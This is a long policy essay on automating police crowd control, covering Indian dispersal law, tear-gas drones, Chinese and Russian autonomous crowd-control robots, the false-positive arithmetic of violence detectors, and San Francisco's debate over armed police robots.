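Tech Policy Press reported during the farmers' protest that India had no law regulating how police use drones. The general law on breaking up crowds still applied. The Constitution guarantees a right to assemble "peaceably and without arms", subject to reasonable restrictions for public order and other aims. The detailed rules are in two codes that took effect in July 2024 and largely keep the wording of older laws.

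The first is the criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita. Under section 189, an assembly of five or more people is unlawful if they share one of several listed aims, which include overawing a public servant by criminal force, resisting the execution of a law, and committing mischief, trespass or another offence. An assembly that starts lawfully can become unlawful. To be guilty of membership, a person must know the facts that make the assembly unlawful and intentionally join it or stay in it.

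The second is the code of criminal procedure, the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita. Section 148 lets an executive magistrate (an official with powers over public order) or the officer in charge of a police station command an assembly to disperse. If the station officer is absent, any officer ranked sub-inspector or higher may give the command. It can cover an unlawful assembly or any group of five or more that is likely to disturb the public peace. The same officials may use force if people do not leave, or without a command if the assembly's conduct shows it is determined to stay.

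The two codes therefore treat individuals differently. A court must consider what a person knew and intended before convicting them of membership, but the power to disperse applies to the whole assembly, including people who don't know what is happening at the front.

Section 163 of the procedure code lets magistrates act before a crowd gathers. They can issue written orders forbidding an act in a given place to prevent harms such as danger to life or a disturbance of public tranquillity. These orders normally last up to two months. In Chandigarh, the marchers defied the district magistrate's orders, and The Pioneer's *QIM Chandigarh protest* (2026) reports that the police arrested eight people for disobeying a lawful order.

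Together these sections can allow police to use force to enforce a ban even if no one has been violent. If a magistrate bans a march, disobeying the ban can be an offence. Five people who set out to disobey it arguably share the object of committing an offence, which would make their assembly unlawful. An officer may then order them to leave and use force if they stay. Software could apply these steps using a date, a map and a headcount.

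The Supreme Court of India has limited both when the authorities may prohibit a gathering and how police may disperse it. Its *Ramlila Maidan* ruling (2012) concerned a night in June 2011 when Delhi police cleared supporters of a yoga teacher, Baba Ramdev, from a ground where they were sleeping. The Court held that a prohibitory order must rest on a real threat, not an imagined or merely possible one. It found nothing that justified driving out a sleeping crowd in the middle of the night, and faulted the police for not giving people enough time to leave. It also held the organisers partly responsible for what followed.

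*Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India* (2020) arose from restrictions on movement and communication in Jammu and Kashmir. The Court held that magistrates may not use prohibitory orders to suppress the legitimate expression of opinion or grievance. They must state the material facts so that a court can review the order, and choose the least intrusive measure. A program that checked only whether a ban existed would not test whether the ban met these requirements.

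The Punjab and Haryana High Court considered the Chandigarh protest in August 2026. It said that authorities should not ordinarily interfere with peaceful protest but are "duty-bound" to act when a protest turns violent or threatens public safety (LiveLaw, 2026). They must do so "in accordance with law", which means following the codes and the limits on them.

### From the order to the gas

Together, the codes and the two Supreme Court rulings give an officer five steps to follow. Each step includes something a machine could check and something a person has to evaluate.

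| Step | A machine could check | Someone must evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the assembly | Whether at least five people are there, and whether a written ban covers the place and date | What object they share, whether they are likely to disturb the peace, and whether the ban was justified |
| Order it to disperse | The rank of the official who gave the order, and how loud it was in different parts of the crowd | Whether everyone needs to leave, or arresting a few people would be enough |
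| Allow time | How many minutes have passed and how wide the exits are | Whether these people, some of them perhaps old or hurt, have had a fair chance to go |
| Observe | How many remain and which way they are moving | Whether those who remain are refusing, trapped or unaware of the order |
| Use minimum force | The wind, the number of shells used and the distance to the nearest homes | Whether force is still necessary, whether something milder would work, and when to stop |

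A machine might do some of this better than a tired officer. Suppose 2,000 people have to leave through a three-metre gap, and one person a second can pass through each metre. They would need about 11 minutes, so a ten-minute deadline would leave about 200 people inside who had done nothing wrong. Software could work that out before anyone announced the deadline. It could also play the order in Punjabi and Hindi and record where people could hear it.

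Even weapons are hard to classify. Sikhs carry a blade called a kirpan as an article of faith, and the Constitution treats wearing and carrying it as part of practising their religion. A camera system that counted blades at a Sikh march could therefore classify religious observance as evidence of an armed crowd. The police said that people in Chandigarh were swinging swords at the barricades. To distinguish this from carrying a kirpan, someone has to consider what each person is doing with the blade.

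It is unclear how closely the police followed the steps that day. Bajwa reports repeated appeals to protesters to move back, and Mehta, in *Tear Gas, Water Cannons Used On Qaumi Insaaf Morcha Protesters In Chandigarh*, describes Kaur asking them to keep the peace. But an appeal for calm is not an order to leave. The police could argue that no order was needed, because people who drag away barricades with tractors have shown that they are determined to go on. That is a fair description of the people with the tractors, but it is little evidence of what the rest of the march would have done.

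Singh's account is the most troubling at the observing step. The barricade stood at a bridge, and when the police fired gas, the crowd stampeded and people became trapped. A sensor that only counted the people still near the barricade would have recorded a crowd that had not dispersed. An officer or program that treated this as defiance might have released more gas on people trying to escape it.

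Section 149 requires the armed forces to use as little force as they can while still dispersing the assembly. Section 148, which covers the police, contains no such requirement, so the limit on police force comes mainly from the Constitution and the courts. Kumar said his force would use gas drones only in exceptional cases where its personnel risked injury. That condition is narrower than anything in section 148, but it leaves out the risk to everyone else, and officers at a barricade face some risk of injury whenever a protest turns rough.

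### A weapon that reaches everyone

Better aim protects bystanders less from tear gas than from most weapons, because the gas spreads. In a hypothetical example, six men with swords stand in a crowd with two people per square metre. A shell bursts exactly between them, and the gas spreads ten metres in every direction. The cloud covers about 314 square metres and reaches around 630 people, fewer than one in a hundred of whom are carrying swords. If the shell had burst five metres away, the cloud would have reached a similar number of people, probably including all six men.

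The force test depends on what each person is doing. Someone who releases gas cannot judge 630 people separately, whether he throws the shell, launches it or drops it from a drone. The gas also keeps spreading after he decides to release it, so a man who drops his sword as soon as he hears the shell land will breathe the same gas as one who raises his.

The police did treat people individually elsewhere that day. According to The Tribune, they booked 21 people, many of them by name, under specific sections of the law. The 21 included nine people from two vehicles in which officers had found four swords. A court can consider the evidence against each person booked and acquit some, but nobody who breathed the gas will get a comparable hearing about whether they deserved it.

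Gas can still be the least bad choice. If men with swords are about to break through a line of officers, the alternatives may be a baton charge or gunfire, and both could cause far worse injuries. A drone might help, because it can reach an armed group behind the front row without gassing everyone in between. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts tear gas as a last resort. Amnesty International (2024), writing about Shambhu, set similar conditions, but would limit gas to generalised violence and ban police from dropping it from drones.

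A drone's height and reach also make it easier to drop gas in the wrong part of a crowd. Gas thrown from a police line lands near the front, and people can usually escape by moving back. Gas dropped at the rear may drive them towards the barricades, where officers could mistake the rush for an attack. An operator has to know where people can go before choosing where to drop the shell. Distance may affect both what an operator can see and how readily he uses force.

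Tear gas would be one of the easiest police crowd-control weapons to automate, because releasing it requires no judgement about any particular person. A drone needs only a position, a wind reading and an estimate of how many people have stayed. A robot that fires a net, by contrast, has to find the right person in a moving crowd, which engineers find difficult.

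## Robots designed to act on their own

A Chinese company, Nexwise, already sells a robot dog that fires a net, apparently without waiting for an officer's command. Nexwise showed it in September 2026 at a police technology fair in Lianyungang, Jiangsu. In *How to catch a baddie*, Tay (2026) reported for The Straits Times that the dog fires when somebody raises a knife in front of it. It is supposedly trained to respond on its own to more than 200 scenarios, including suspicious or hostile behaviour. If that description is right, the dog automates the decision to use force, which the drones that dropped gas at Chandigarh, Shambhu and Gaza did not.

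According to Tay, 30 Chinese cities in nine provinces have bought devices such as the dog. The regions of Ningxia and Guangxi and the coastal city of Zhuhai use it on their streets, and Tay reports that it was also used at China's 2025 National Games and other major public events. Nexwise exports the dog and other products to more than 20 countries and is in talks with private security firms in Malaysia.

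These claims need some caution. Tay gives no source for the sales figures, which could well have come from the company, and was in China on a programme organised by the China Public Diplomacy Association. Tay photographed the dog netting someone, but a demonstration is weak evidence of how often it would pick the wrong person in a crowd. The article cites no independent test. Nor does it report whether the dogs at the National Games carried loaded nets or acted on their own, or whether one has ever netted a member of the public. A city could have bought the dog and used it only as a mobile camera.

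Nexwise has also given a different account of who controls its robot dogs. In April 2026 Zeng Yuanyuan, the manager whom Tay later interviewed, described a net-firing model to the defence publication Janes at an arms fair in Kuala Lumpur. According to Mandal (2026), in *DSA 2026*, the dog detects possible threats, alerts a command centre and can lock on to a target. Operators can then send it further instructions remotely, such as playing a spoken warning. Mandal does not state who fires the net.

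Both accounts could be true. Mandal's dog weighed 15 kilograms, while the one on the website of ZanX, a Nexwise subsidiary, weighs 59, so there are at least two models. A single machine might also work both ways, since ZanX advertises remote control as well as autonomous patrols, recognition of dangerous behaviour and automatic warnings. Its page gives the dog's top speed (4 metres a second) and the steepest slope it can climb, but not how often it mistakes an innocent person for a threat.

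So whether the dog is autonomous may depend on a setting, and a police force that bought it as a remote-controlled machine might be able to change it later without buying anything new. Even in the April version, software seems to choose the target, so an operator who fired at whatever the dog had locked on to would be deciding very little.

### What counts as a raised knife

There is a good case for reacting to a raised knife automatically. A man who lifts a knife over someone may be a second or two from stabbing them, so if the nearest officer is fifty metres away, the robot dog might save a life. A net is much less likely to kill the man than a bullet, and a robot can get close without putting an officer in danger.

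But the rule "fire when someone raises a knife" also covers many harmless scenes. A cook at a protest camp lifts a cleaver every time she chops an onion. Engineers could exempt people working at a food stall, but the exemption would also cover a man who grabs the cook's cleaver and attacks her behind the counter. They could then limit it to people who have a chopping board in front of them and nobody within reach, but the robot would then fire on the cook if she was chopping when a second cook came to help.

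A stage prop is harder to judge because it is meant to look like a weapon. In a street play about a massacre, an actor playing a killer raises a cardboard dagger above another performer. On camera, the painted cardboard may look like steel. An officer would probably notice the costumes, the audience and the victim reciting a speech, and realize it was a play. Netting the actor would also stop the protest, because the group is protesting through the play.

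For a Sikh who carries a kirpan, a rule about *raised* knives is better than one about all knives. The dog would leave alone a marcher whose kirpan stays in its sheath, but the blade-counting camera discussed in connection with Chandigarh would not. The dog could still net a man who briefly lifts his kirpan while adjusting the strap. If engineers exempted kirpans entirely, the software would have to infer from a person's appearance whether he was a Sikh, and would then treat two people holding similar blades differently because of their apparent religion. The exemption would also fail to protect anyone from an attacker who carried a kirpan.

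The list of scenarios can also be too short. A driver might accelerate towards the back of a march, or someone might pour petrol over an occupied tent. If no scenario covers the event, the robot dog may do nothing, or it may respond as if the event were the most similar one in its training. An officer could recognise the danger without having seen that exact situation before. The gap matters more if the police have sent fewer officers because they have a robot dog.

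The fact that the list contains two hundred scenarios is poor evidence that it is adequate. Just ten yes-or-no facts about a scene, such as whether the object is a blade, whether anyone is within reach and whether the person holding it is a child, combine in 1,024 ways. The list may still be adequate, because many of those combinations call for the same response and a trained model can sometimes handle scenes that weren't in its training data. A buyer would learn more by testing the robot dog on scenes its engineers had never seen.

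Deciding whether to publish the list is difficult. People can only avoid setting off the machine by accident if they know what sets it off, which is the benefit Kaplow saw in clear rules, but an attacker could read the same list and keep his knife low. CJTTEC's *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications*, an American guide for police, recommends that forces considering a robot dog work with the community to define its purpose and the scenarios for its use, and share their policies openly. That advice seems sound for a machine that fires nets, even if some technical details stay secret, because a Sikh congregation would probably have raised the kirpan problem early if consulted.

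Correctly detecting a knife does not settle how to respond to it. *Robot Police Officers* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a video from June 2026 in which sheriff's deputies in Sacramento County, California, faced an armed man who was hiding in a cluttered house and had not responded to negotiators. Their drone pilots found him in a corner of the garage and used a strong magnet on a drone to pull the knife out of his hand. Police would have less time if someone raised a knife in a crowd, but a rule to use the net as soon as a knife is detected would still skip the milder measures, such as a shouted warning, that the necessity test requires them to consider.

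Someone tangled in the net may be unable to break his fall with his hands, and he may be trampled if the crowd then runs. In a tight crowd, the net may also catch the people on either side of him.

### Machines that leave the trigger to a person

The National Defense University's AnBot, a Chinese police robot, went on show in Chongqing in 2016. It could patrol autonomously for up to eight hours, but the Washington Times (2016), quoting the official People's Daily, reported that control personnel would deploy its electric riot-control device remotely.

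News reports can blur that difference. Heise's *Fighting crime* describes the RT-G, a ball-shaped robot that Chinese police were testing, as identifying criminals with AI and arresting them autonomously. ČT24's *Čínská policie testuje hlídkující roboty se sítěmi a slzným plynem*, a Czech television report on the same machine, lists tear gas and an optional net launcher among its equipment, but adds that the robots had not yet worked autonomously and that a human operator controlled them remotely. Heise was probably describing what the makers hoped the robot would do, while ČT24 described how it was actually being used. Something similar could explain the two accounts of the Nexwise dog.

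The Fuxi robot looks more alarming than any of these, but an operator appears to control it much more closely. NORINCO, a state-owned arms company, showed the humanoid with a riot shield and baton at a robotics conference in Beijing in August 2026. Minfin, a Ukrainian site relaying the Japanese news agency Kyodo, reports that it can detect suspicious people, copy police baton movements and push people back with its shield. Its developers used data on how armed police officers move, which may help it swing a baton but not judge when a blow is justified.

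A control system transmits an operator's movements to Fuxi in real time, and Minfin notes that nothing in the public demonstrations suggests the robot decides on force itself. Remote control could still lead to excessive force. An officer pushing with a real shield can feel somebody's ribs against it and ease off. Unless the controls convey some of that resistance, a remote operator who decides to push may crush a protester against a wall without knowing how much force he is using.

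Designers have also put nets and similar devices under a person's control. At the Lianyungang fair, a manufacturer showed a single-seat aircraft that can carry a net launcher. According to Global Times' *GT on the spot*, the pilot locks on to a target by looking at it through a helmet and then deploys the net. An American company, Wrap, has announced a drone that restrains people with a tether, and DroneXL (2025) reports that a human pilot decides when to release the tether. So police who want to restrain someone from a safe distance do not need a machine that decides for them. Autonomy could add speed, or let a few people run many machines.

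China's traffic robots, by contrast, have autonomy but no weapons. Reuters' *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) describes the T2, a 1.88-metre robot on trial at a busy junction in Hangzhou. It spots e-bike riders without helmets, gives them a polite warning and moves its arms in time with the traffic lights. It cannot arrest anyone. If it mistakes a helmet for a hat, the rider gets an undeserved warning and can ride on.

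The T2 makes its own decisions, but mistakes like that do little harm and she can ignore them. Police could run the Nexwise dog similarly, letting it patrol, detect knives and shout warnings while an officer controlled the net. This would delay the net by a second or two, which would rarely matter, and the cook with the cleaver would only get a loud warning to put it down.

### A drone that looks for unauthorised rallies

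Specialists at the Volgograd academy of Russia's interior ministry have patented a patrol drone for watching mass events. The Russian news site Klops summarised the patent on 24 February 2026 from a report by the state agency TASS. The drone could detect that a rally is unauthorised and respond by warning participants through a loudspeaker or using "special means" to stop the violation. It would carry at least four small canisters that spray red-pepper extract, with laser pointers beside the barrels.

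The account in Klops does not make clear who decides to fire. The quadcopter it describes has remote control and laser pointers that an operator could use to aim, so the inventors may well have intended a human to operate it. But the account also describes the device itself as detecting and responding, without mentioning a person in between. Even a clear answer in the patent would not bind a police force that later built the drone, because a patent describes an invention, not the orders police would work under.

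Camera images don't show whether a rally is authorised. Software would have to detect a crowd and compare its time and place with a list of permits. That check alone would also flag people waiting for a late bus, mourners outside a church and office workers outside during a fire drill. To exclude these groups, engineers would have to make the software look for signs of protest, such as placards, chanting or people facing a speaker. Thirty people could then stand on a pavement undisturbed, but if some of them raised placards, that act of expression would expose the group to pepper spray.

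A missing permit, unlike a raised knife, is not evidence that someone may be about to get hurt. Whether police may break up a peaceful gathering merely because nobody gave notice of it is a separate legal question, and even if they may, each use of the spray has to pass the force test. Everyone at a rally of 300 people lacks the same permission, so the missing permit gives a drone with four canisters no reason to spray one person rather than another. Someone would have to choose the targets on other grounds, perhaps because they were nearest the front or looked like leaders, and neither is a reason for using force on them.

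The inventors suggested several other uses, including guarding premises, broadcasting messages at campaign events and scaring off aggressive animals. Pepper spray may be a reasonable response to a charging dog, but the same hardware would need quite different limits over a rally, and the description that Klops relays does not indicate what those would be.

### Riot control with nobody at the scene

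A Chinese proposal would automate a whole police operation. Du Bo, of the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, led the team that described it in the Chinese journal *Command Control & Simulation*. The People's Armed Police is the paramilitary force that China uses against riots and terrorism. Stephen Chen reported on the paper in the South China Morning Post on 20 April 2026, in an article that the Hoover Institution (2026) lists as "China's armed police mull riot control with zero human contact". The Italian newspaper Il Giornale and the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun also summarised the proposal, citing that article.

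In the scenario, rumours of a military coup bring a crowd into the central square of a large city, where it attacks government buildings. No police officer or soldier goes in. Il Giornale describes four stages, which an AI command system coordinates:

1. Reconnaissance machines scan the crowd and identify the people stirring it up.
2. Blocking machines set up physical barriers to stop the crowd advancing.
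3. Machines for "cognitive warfare" broadcast messages to the crowd and cut its communications.
4. Drones, unmanned armoured vehicles and robot dogs arrest the agitators already identified, mostly with nets and tasers.

The planners expect everyone else to leave voluntarily. Human supervisors stay away from the scene and set the machines' ethical limits instead of giving tactical orders.

According to Il Giornale, the scenario calls Taipei "New City" and assumes that China has already taken control of Taiwan, while "external powers" incite violence there. Because the scenario includes an attack, the machines never have to determine whether the assembly is peaceful, which is the first legal question for a commander. A real commander might see a frightened crowd in a square, two broken windows and a hundred conflicting messages about a coup.

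It is also a scenario, not a trial with real machines. Du had co-written an earlier paper for the same journal, *Unmanned combat concept based on DoDAF research on systematic description method* (Li, Du and Liu, 2025), which set out a way to describe concepts for unmanned operations and applied it to one of capture and control. Such planning papers show what some researchers consider worth studying, not that the force has adopted the idea. Wu Husheng, who represented the same university at a counter-terrorism forum, told Global Times' *GT on the Spot* (2026) that collaboration between humans and machines would be a major priority, which does not suggest that the institution has decided to do without people.

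### What the ethical limits would have to contain

To replace a commander's orders, the ethical limits that supervisors set would have to settle at least the following matters before the crowd gathered.

- What must happen before the operation can start, and whether a person has to confirm that it has happened.
- Who counts as an agitator. The label might cover somebody who invented the rumour of a coup, somebody who believed it and passed it on, or only somebody urging the crowd to attack. Under the American incitement test, only the last could be punishable.
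- How certain the software must be that it has the right person, and what it should do when it is less certain.
- Which conduct justifies a net or a taser, and whether there are people, such as children or the injured, on whom the machines may never use them.
- Which exits the barriers must leave open. People cannot disperse from a square that a robot has sealed, and ambulances have to get in.
- What area loses communications and for how long, and whether emergency calls still work.
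- When the machines must stop, for example because a man has put his hands up or because the supervisors have lost contact with them.
- Who is responsible for checking the machines' decisions and for compensating people they injure by mistake.

To set limits that covered all of this, the supervisors would have to write many tactical orders without seeing the crowd. If they wrote only that force must be necessary and proportionate, the software would have to decide what that meant in the square. Either way, they would not have meaningful human control over each net and taser. They could regain some of it by watching the operation with the ability to halt individual machines, but then they would be doing more than setting limits.

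Cutting communications needs its own justification because it restricts speech directly. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to receive information as well as to share it, so a shutdown has to be lawful, necessary and proportionate even if no robot touches anybody. In a district with 10,000 residents per square kilometre, a jammer with a 500-metre range would cut off nearly 8,000 residents as well as the crowd, including anyone trying to call a doctor.

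The planners want the shutdown because they think protesters who cannot spread their message will go home. They might, and a shutdown could also stop someone directing an attack by phone. But this crowd gathered because of a false rumour, and without the internet people can no longer check the rumour or receive any organiser's message asking them to stay calm. They are left with announcements from the authorities' machines. People who think that soldiers have seized the government may not believe those announcements, and some would see a sudden blackout as proof of the coup.

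Police could take the milder step of leaving the network running and publishing a correction that people could compare with other sources. They could also ask a platform to remove a specific message calling for an attack. Neither measure would work every time, but a commander who had not tried or considered them would struggle to show that cutting off the whole district was the least intrusive option.

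### Whether it would avoid bloodshed

Some security analysts think the approach could help authorities avoid bloodshed, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's summary of the South China Morning Post. They were thinking of earlier crackdowns that did lasting harm to society and serious political damage. Machines with nets would probably kill fewer people than frightened soldiers with rifles, and the crowd would have nobody to attack in revenge for an injured friend.

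Remote-controlled machines with the same nets would also offer much of that benefit. The analysts compare using the robots with a massacre, but police facing a crowd can often negotiate, protect the buildings and wait. The robots would save lives if they replaced gunfire, but police might instead use them when they would otherwise have waited, and people who would have gone home unharmed would get hurt.

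The political consequences of violence may themselves protect protesters, because a government that expects deaths, funerals and foreign condemnation has a reason to tolerate a demonstration it dislikes. If it can clear the square without bloodshed, it has less reason to hold back, even though clearing a peaceful protest is unlawful whether or not anyone is hurt. A government also cannot be sure in advance that its soldiers will agree to act against a crowd. Machines that follow limits set by the government would remove that uncertainty.

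Kyunghyang Shinmun also reports other objections from an unnamed expert in Beijing. Misidentification could harm innocent civilians, and it would be hard to decide who was responsible. Hackers could target the central AI system and its communications network. Hacking is more dangerous here than with a single drone, because one intruder might gain control of the barriers, loudspeakers and tasers together. Engineers could reduce this danger by letting each machine work independently when the network fails, but supervisors would then lose their best chance of stopping a machine that had gone wrong.

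### Twenty violent people in a crowd of ten thousand

Misidentification would be a problem even with a good detector. Il Giornale reports that machines would have to distinguish a violent instigator from a panicked passer-by in a dense, chaotic crowd. Neither newspaper's summary gives the proposed system's error rate, but the rate would have to be very low.

In a hypothetical march of 10,000 people, 20 are violent. Software checks each person once, catching 95 per cent of the violent people and wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the others. It therefore flags 19 violent people and 499 peaceful ones. Of these 518 people, fewer than 4 per cent are violent.

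The proportion of violent people and the rate of wrong flags vary across the table, but the detector always catches 95 per cent of those who are violent.

| Violent people among 10,000 | Peaceful people wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 19 | 499 | 4% |
| 20 | 1% | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
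| None | 5% | 0 | 500 | 0% |

If the software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of people, a robot that netted everyone flagged would net the wrong person about five times out of six. Engineers would have to cut that rate to about 0.2 per cent for even half the flags to be right. They could make the software more cautious, but it would then usually miss more violent people.

The same detector would look impressive in a riot. In the row with 2,000 violent people, more than four in five flags are right, although the software is no better than in the first row. A force that had tried it only in riots would overestimate how often its flags are right at an ordinary march.

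A supplier's test could mislead in the same way. If engineers showed the software 1,000 video clips, half of them violent, it might flag 475 of the violent clips and 25 of the peaceful ones. They could then truthfully report that 95 per cent of its flags were correct. At the march, where only one person in 500 is violent, only 4 per cent of its flags would be correct. A useful test would use footage of crowds in which violence is as rare as at real protests. It would report missed violence and wrong flags separately, and break down the wrong flags by group.

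Checking people repeatedly can raise or lower the number wrongly flagged. If a robot checked everyone once a minute for an hour, with a 1 per cent error rate and independent errors, it would wrongly flag about 45 per cent of the peaceful marchers at least once, or some 4,500 people. If it acted only when two checks in a row agreed, a single pair of checks would wrongly flag about one person and still catch 18 of the 20. But real errors are seldom independent. A woman swinging a flagpole looks much the same a second later, so the second check is likely to repeat the first mistake.

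Force can also change the behaviour the detector monitors. When a robot nets the wrong man, the people around him may run, shove and raise their arms to protect their heads, and the software might classify some of these movements as violent. The 1 per cent rate that engineers measured in a calm crowd would no longer apply, and each new net could set off more false alarms.

A weak detector may still help if officers use its flags only to decide where to look. At the 1 per cent rate, one officer who spent half a minute on each of the 119 flags would need about an hour, which is too long to stop someone from throwing a bottle. Most people wrongly flagged would never know, provided the officers dismissed the flag and deleted the record.

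The totals are dangerous even if no robot fires a net. In the last row of the table, nobody is violent, but the software still reports 500 people as violent. A commander who saw that number might conclude that the march had turned violent and order everyone to leave. The officers sent to clear the street would then meet 10,000 peaceful people who did not know what they were accused of.

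## Dallas, San Francisco and American rules for armed police robots

In July 2016 a gunman attacked police officers at a protest march in Dallas, Texas. He killed five of them, wounded others and barricaded himself in a building. The police killed him by detonating about a pound of C4 explosive attached to a Remotec F-5, a bomb-disposal robot. According to Joh's *Policing Police Robots* (2016), this was the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot.

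The robot was remote-controlled and could not make decisions. American debate over armed police robots has therefore focused mostly on when officers may hurt someone from a distance, and much less on machines like the Nexwise dog.

### Whether the police had to kill him

The Dallas police have a strong case on proportionality, since the gunman had already killed five people and was still armed. They had also tried negotiating, but the talks broke down, as Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari note in *Regulating Police Robots*. To arrest him, officers would have had to come within range of a man who was trying to kill police.

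The doubt is about necessity, especially whether the threat was immediate in Heyns's sense of seconds rather than hours. A man surrounded in a building may be unable to shoot anyone until somebody approaches him. If the police could clear the area and keep him where he was, they could wait for him to tire or start talking again. The danger to officers was a good reason not to send them in, but it was a reason to kill him only if the police could not safely leave him there, for example because he could still fire at people outside or might break out.

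A robot that can approach an armed man without risking an officer may also make milder measures possible. In the same year, as Isaacs and colleagues recount, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker. That might not have worked on the Dallas gunman, who could have shot at the robot. But an improvised bomb was a crude choice. An officer with a rifle can shoot a gunman without wrecking the room and can lower the rifle if the man drops his gun, but nobody can accept a surrender once a bomb has gone off.

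### San Francisco changes its mind

San Francisco police wrote rules for using robots to kill because of AB 481, a California law on military equipment. The law requires every police force in the state to report its military-style weapons each year and lets elected local authorities accept or reject the rules for using them (Mission Local, 2022). In San Francisco, that authority is the Board of Supervisors.

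Aaron Peskin, who chaired the committee considering the draft, added a sentence that barred police from using robots for any force against people. The police crossed it out the following week, according to Boing Boing's *San Francisco Police Department wants to use robots to kill suspects* (2022). Their replacement allowed robots to kill only "when risk of loss of life to members of the public or officers" was imminent and outweighed any other available force option. A police spokesman told Mission Local that the department had no specific plan to use robots this way and expected to need them only in rare and exceptional circumstances.

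On 29 November 2022 the board approved the policy by eight votes to three. Before voting, it added a requirement that one of three senior police leaders approve each use, according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco considers arming law enforcement robots*. The police planned to arm the robots with explosives, as in Dallas. Their chief, William Scott, called this "a last resort option" in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022).

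The policy needed a second vote, and opponents organised in the week between votes. Demonstrators protested outside City Hall on 5 December. The next day the board banned robots from using deadly force for now and sent the question back to a committee. *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (Associated Press, in OPB, 2022) describes the vote as unanimous, while *SFPD's killer robots are off the table for now* (San Francisco Bay View) gives it as eight to three. Police Magazine (2022) credits activists' pressure with changing the minds of supervisors such as Gordon Mar. Across the bay, Oakland's police had dropped a similar proposal within a week in October.

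The reversal did not restore Peskin's sentence, which would have barred robots from using any force. The ban covers only deadly force, so it does not stop the police from fitting a robot with pepper spray.

### Which words a program could apply

The rule required a senior leader's approval. Software could easily check whether one of the three leaders had signed, but not whether the decision was right.

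The draft also listed when police could use robots at all, and the list mixed rules with standards. Executing a warrant is a clear condition because an officer either has a warrant or does not, while "critical incidents" and "exigent circumstances" are much more open to interpretation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the policy partly for this reason, warning that police could define those terms broadly enough to bring armed robots to a protest (EFF, 2022).

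"Imminent" is a standard, and Dallas shows how much can depend on how it is interpreted. One officer might take it to mean that the gunman is about to fire at somebody he can see, while another might take it to mean that he could start shooting again at any moment. Engineers could write either interpretation into a program, but they would be choosing between two policies.

The last part of the condition is odder, because it compares a risk with a tactic rather than with another risk. The police probably meant that no other kind of force would deal with the danger. Even on that reading, the robot is compared only with other kinds of force, so a commander could satisfy the wording without considering waiting or negotiating.

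The condition was apparently stricter by the time the board voted. Har and Lauer (2022), in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*, report that the approved policy covered extreme situations in which no alternative was available. Waiting would count as an alternative, so someone would again have to predict what it would achieve.

### A reasonable officer who is somewhere else

American constitutional law judges police force by a standard rather than a fixed rule. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that officers who seize someone may use only reasonable force, and said that reasonableness is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application". Courts consider the circumstances of each case, including how serious the suspected crime is, whether the person poses an immediate threat, and whether he is resisting or running away.

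American courts judge police use of force from the position of "a reasonable officer on the scene" and allow for the "split-second judgments" officers often have to make. Both phrases fit a robot badly. Enemark (2021) points out in *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing* that, on a strict reading, an officer who uses force by remote control has no defence of reasonableness because he is not on the scene.

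A court could instead ask what a reasonable operator would have done with the same video feed. That seems fairer to the operator, but it could reward a police force for buying a poor camera. If the picture was too blurred to tell a phone from a gun, mistaking one for the other would look reasonable. The court would also have to examine the decision to rely on that camera.

An operator may still have to act within a second to stop a stabbing, and then the allowance for haste makes sense. It makes much less sense for an autonomous machine, because the engineer who decided how far a man must raise his arm before the robot sprays him may have had months to think about it.

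### What a machine would have to remember

*Barnes v. Felix* (2025) makes automating force harder because it requires courts to consider all the circumstances of a police shooting, including what led up to it. An officer had shot a driver during a traffic stop, and the Supreme Court rejected the lower courts' approach of asking only whether the officer was in danger at the moment he fired. The justices left open how much it matters if the officer helped create the danger.

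If a protester raises a flagpole within reach of an officer and an autonomous robot sprays him, a log of the two seconds before the spray would make the robot's decision look sound. Ten minutes of records might show that the police had blocked the only way out, that the man had twice asked to leave, and that the officer had just grabbed his banner. They might also show that he had already hit two people with the pole.

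To capture that history, the machine would need a record of the orders police gave and where people could hear them, which exits were open, what officers and other machines had done to the man, and what he had done before. It would also have to identify the man with the pole as the same man who had asked to leave. Nobody can tell in advance whose history will matter, so the system would have to track everyone. A two-hour march of 300 people would mean recording 600 hours of individual movements.

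Such a record could itself discourage people from marching. Enemark describes a large unarmed drone that circled over Minneapolis for about three hours during the May 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Thirty-five members of Congress objected that such surveillance of protesters could have a "chilling effect". Police could reduce the harm by locking the footage and deleting it within days unless someone used force, but marchers would have to trust them to do it.

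Weighing the history is harder than recording it. *Barnes* doesn't specify how far back to look or how much weight to give each event. A programmer who limits the search to thirty seconds only makes the moment of threat a little longer. With no limit, a bottle that a woman threw forty minutes ago might count against her, even though she has spent the last half hour bandaging people's cuts. An officer who has just arrived doesn't know about the bottle or the bandages. A good log could help that officer, and later a court, without a machine drawing any conclusion from it.

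### Patience and convenience

A remote operator cannot claim self-defence, so he can wait before using force unless somebody else is in danger. In Enemark's example, a suspect makes a sudden movement but is only reaching for a phone. A drone operator can take the time to see what is in the suspect's hand.

There is a little evidence that protecting officers reduces force. Enemark cites a report from Northern Ireland of "a drastic reduction in the use of force" after police there received body-length shields and fireproof overalls. But those officers were still in the street, where they could talk to people, push with an open hand and make arrests. A drone can talk through a loudspeaker, but it can't push or arrest anyone. The least force it can use is a weapon that works at range, such as a spray, a taser or rubber bullets, even when holding someone's arm would have been enough.

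Drones have no gentle way to move people, which is a serious objection to using them at a sit-down protest. Two officers can lift a seated woman and carry her to the pavement, but a drone operator, however patient and kind, has only a warning and a canister. If she ignores the warning, he can choose not to use the canister, but then he cannot carry out an order to clear the road.

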